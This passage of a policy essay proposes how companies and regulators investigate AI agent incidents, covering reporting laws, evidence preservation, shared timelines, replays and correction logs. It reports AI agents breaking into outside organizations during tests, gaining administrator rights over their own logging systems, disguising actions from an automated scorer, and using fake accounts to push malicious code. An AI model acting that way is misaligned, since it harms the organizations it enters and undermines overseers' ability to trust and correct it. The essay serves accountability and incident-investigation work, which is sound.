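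Incidents during testing are another difficulty, because the European law excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers could argue at length over whether that exception applies to a test that was supposed to be closed but reached real companies by accident. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale when it helped attack Hugging Face, so at least part of that incident would be harder to exclude.

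California's law has no general exception for tests, but it defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Most of the definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face attack fell far short of this. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe and the test wasn't designed to provoke the deception. OpenAI's agents disguised some of their actions, but METR found that this rarely seemed aimed at deceiving humans, as opposed to the automated scorer. The developer would be the first to decide whether this counted as a critical safety incident.

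New York's law builds on California's and mainly shortens the deadline. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027 but takes a different approach. It will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor might discover that a developer doesn't pass warnings to its contractors, but an annual audit is a poor substitute for an investigation that begins the week of the incident.

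### How did the victims find out?

A reporting deadline helps only if someone knows an incident has happened. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems and stopped it, but when Anthropic contacted the organizations its models had entered, the two it could reach hadn't detected anything.

The Australian government waited longer, until September 2026, to be told that an OpenAI agent had got into a portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". If a state agency can go three months without learning of an intrusion, a small pharmacy wholesaler is unlikely to find out sooner.

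Requiring victims to report won't solve this, because a victim can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, has required organizations since 2022 to report cyber incidents within six hours, but the six hours start only when the organization notices the incident.

The developer may not know either. Anthropic had to search about 481 million transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) points out that European reporting duties begin only when a company knows about an incident. A developer that seldom checks its transcripts will therefore have fewer deadlines to meet. A law could remove this advantage by requiring developers to search the records of risky tests within, say, a week, and to warn anyone whose systems a model may have entered without waiting to learn the cause.

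The Next Web reported that OpenAI has asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. Researchers then said OpenAI's own agents had used at least ten websites it hadn't disclosed. That doesn't make the proposal bad, since it would bind OpenAI too.

### Who should investigate?

In 2016, before the current AI companies' products existed, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a public investigator called the National Algorithms Safety Board. It would be partly modelled on the NTSB and would review both harmful failures and plans for new systems.

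After a shared incident, an investigator needs to get evidence from several companies, but the bills that followed OpenAI's July announcement had other aims. The AI Kill Switch Act would let federal authorities halt AI models, which could stop an incident. Another bill, from a bipartisan group of six House members, would require security audits by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, Reuters (2026) reported. Those audits might prevent an incident. In September, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, said the chance of any AI safety law passing before the November elections might be remote.

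For now, Congress is doing some of this work itself, as the advocacy group Public Citizen had urged. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI a letter with 16 questions and a demand for documents, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He complained that the company had "redacted many important details" from its report and called its handling of the test "reckless". He may be right, but an engineer who reads that before being interviewed will probably seek legal advice before answering questions.

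Hawley's subcommittee also heard from METR's president, who stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Some of METR's facts came from an inquiry whose limits OpenAI had set.

A permanent body would need the power to start an investigation without an invitation and to demand records from contractors, suppliers and customers as well as developers. It would also need the final say over what it publishes, with narrow exceptions for information that attackers could use. Congress should create the body by law, because the government could easily dismiss the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board.

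The main practical objection to a government investigator is that few people have the skills. It would hire from the same small field as METR and the AI companies, so many of its staff would know the people they were investigating. Regulators might also object that nobody yet agrees on how to evaluate these systems, as NHTSA did when it declined to require safety reports for automated cars. But an investigator of one accident needs the records of what happened, not an agreed test for every model.

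Companies could adopt most of the following procedure without waiting for Congress, by writing it into their contracts before a test begins.

### Preserve every party's evidence

Each company should copy its records within hours, before anyone repairs or restarts anything. In the pharmacy case, these would include the contractor's network settings, the supplier's update, the wholesaler's order records, and the exact version of the model with its instructions and transcripts. The developer should also keep the records of its two earlier tests, which it might not consider part of the incident.

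OpenAI copied the agents' message board on July 20. By then, agents had administrator rights on the computers that ran it, so they could probably have changed or deleted messages. METR thinks it's unlikely that they did but can't rule it out. Restarts had also erased parts of many transcripts, leaving METR with a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The EU AI Act contains a similar precaution for high-risk systems. Before informing the authorities, a provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

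Storage is fairly cheap, but the contractor may lose several days' work while someone copies its network. Preserving the model is also risky, because a thief would get a working copy of a model that has already broken into companies. OpenAI had good reason to encrypt its research model, but it could still have let named investigators run it on a closed network. That would have been slower and more expensive than locking the model away, but it would have let the investigators test their conclusions.

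### Build one timeline

A shared timeline should record when each event happened, when each company learned of it and which document shows this. Irregular and Anthropic gave different impressions of who alerted whom in July, and a few dated emails could probably settle the question.

Even one company's records can be hard to put in order. OpenAI's transcripts gave approximate times for when each agent started and finished, but not for its individual actions. METR reconstructed those times and checked its method against 20 actions whose exact times OpenAI retrieved. The investigation took six days and $400,000 of computing credits and covered roughly one week at one company, so investigating five companies could take far more time and computing.

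The companies will object that their records contain trade secrets. Irregular's four customers compete with one another, and none would want the others to read its transcripts. A neutral investigator could read all the records and publish only part of what they contain. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and its researchers discuss the most sensitive models only by codename.

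Outsiders can have security problems too. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a key to its account for using public models, and in May tried and failed to get internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Investigators can reduce the risk by working on the company's premises, as they did at OpenAI, and taking only their notes away, but they then depend on the company to provide everything they ask for.

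### List the failures before assigning fault

Each company should be able to add contributing failures to the list, including failures by others, but not remove any. OpenAI's question about the impossible tasks and a question from Hugging Face about June 27 would both have been welcome under this rule.

The list for the pharmacy case might begin like this.

| Party | Contributing failure | Evidence | Who can repair it |
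|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | An update switched off the network block without warning | The update and its notes | Supplier |
| Contractor | Nobody checked the block for six weeks | Maintenance log | Contractor |
| Developer | Nobody told the contractor about two earlier warnings | Test records and emails | Developer, with a contact at the contractor |
| Developer | Nobody was monitoring the model | Staff schedule | Developer |
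| Developer | The model treated a real company as fictional | Transcripts and replays | Developer |
| Wholesaler | Not yet known | Security records | Wholesaler |

Although the wholesaler is a victim, its row matters because other wholesalers may have the same weakness. Leaving the cell open is better than filling it with a guess.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a way to check such a list for gaps by sorting causes into those in the AI system, those in its circumstances and those in its reasoning, such as misunderstanding a request. It argues that public reports rarely include enough to tell these apart, because the evidence is in sensitive records such as an agent's written reasoning. The scheme covers the agent more than the organization using it, so an investigator would also need something like CAST's diagram to notice the missing night shift.

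Making the list takes little extra work once the timeline exists, but one company's terrible failure can be overlooked among other companies' small ones. Investigators can counter this by estimating how much each repair would reduce the risk, and courts can still decide who pays. Investigators should also publish the complete list all at once, so that the first company to find a failure elsewhere doesn't dominate the early news coverage.

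### Test rival causes by re-running the model

Each company probably favours one explanation, and a replay can show whether some of them are wrong. Suppose the developer says its model mistook the wholesaler for a fictional company. Investigators could restart the model just before the attack and add clear evidence that the wholesaler is real. If the model still attacks, the open network and the confusing instructions aren't the whole explanation. Anthropic changed its diagnosis largely because of experiments like this.

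The companies should write down what they expect before anyone runs the test. Otherwise, the developer can call a bad result unrealistic and a good one conclusive.

Results can still be ambiguous. Anthropic's newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK's AISI disagree about why. The newer models may be better trained or better at recognizing a test.

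Replays can take a long time, since the original runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours each. Starting near the important decision saves much of that time. The risk of another attack is manageable if the network is closed. Two companies wrongly believed that Irregular's network was closed, so investigators should test the block themselves first.

Investigators can't replay a human decision, such as the responders' decision on June 27, so they have to rely on messages, schedules and interviews with the people who made it. METR interviewed OpenAI's researchers about the agents and the data, but not about the company's response, which was out of scope.

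### Log corrections to public statements

Every company should keep a public list of claims it has changed, with the original wording, the new wording, the date and the evidence. Anthropic did part of this in September, when it quoted its July diagnosis and explained why it no longer agreed. Microsoft left a false explanation of its stolen key uncorrected online for months after telling the review board that the explanation was wrong.

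A log would also help other companies. If the contractor withdrew its claim that a software defect had caused the breach, customers who had installed the supplier's patch and stopped worrying would know from the log to check their own networks.

Writing the log would take a few hours, but lawyers could reasonably object that a list of everything a company got wrong would help people suing it. Companies might respond by saying less at the start, when victims most need information. Anthropic attributed some of the weakness of its first analysis to its desire to disclose the incidents quickly, and it would be unfortunate to penalise companies for disclosing quickly. One remedy is to let a company label an early claim as provisional and to count a prompt correction in its favour, while still requiring it to correct the claim.

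### Check the repairs later

Companies often test a fix against the incident that prompted it. Anthropic, for example, found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in its own incidents. A stronger test would use cases that the engineers hadn't seen.

Waiting for another accident is a slow way to learn whether a repair works. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs, or about one in 23,500. After *n* runs with no harm, a company can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/*n*, so it would need about 70,500 harmless runs to show that the rate had fallen at all. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it treats runs as independent, and four of the six harmful runs attacked the same target in the same test.

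If the network is now closed, those 70,500 runs would also show very little about the model, because it would have had no chance to attack anyone. Each repair needs its own test. Someone other than the engineers who built the network block should try to get through it, and the model should be run in a simulated internet with no block.

The companies may worry that publishing the details would help attackers, or teach future models what to avoid. They could publish the results and give the methods only to the investigator. The easiest check requires no secrets. Some months after the incident, the investigator sends the developer a fake alert at three in the morning and records how long it takes somebody to stop the test.
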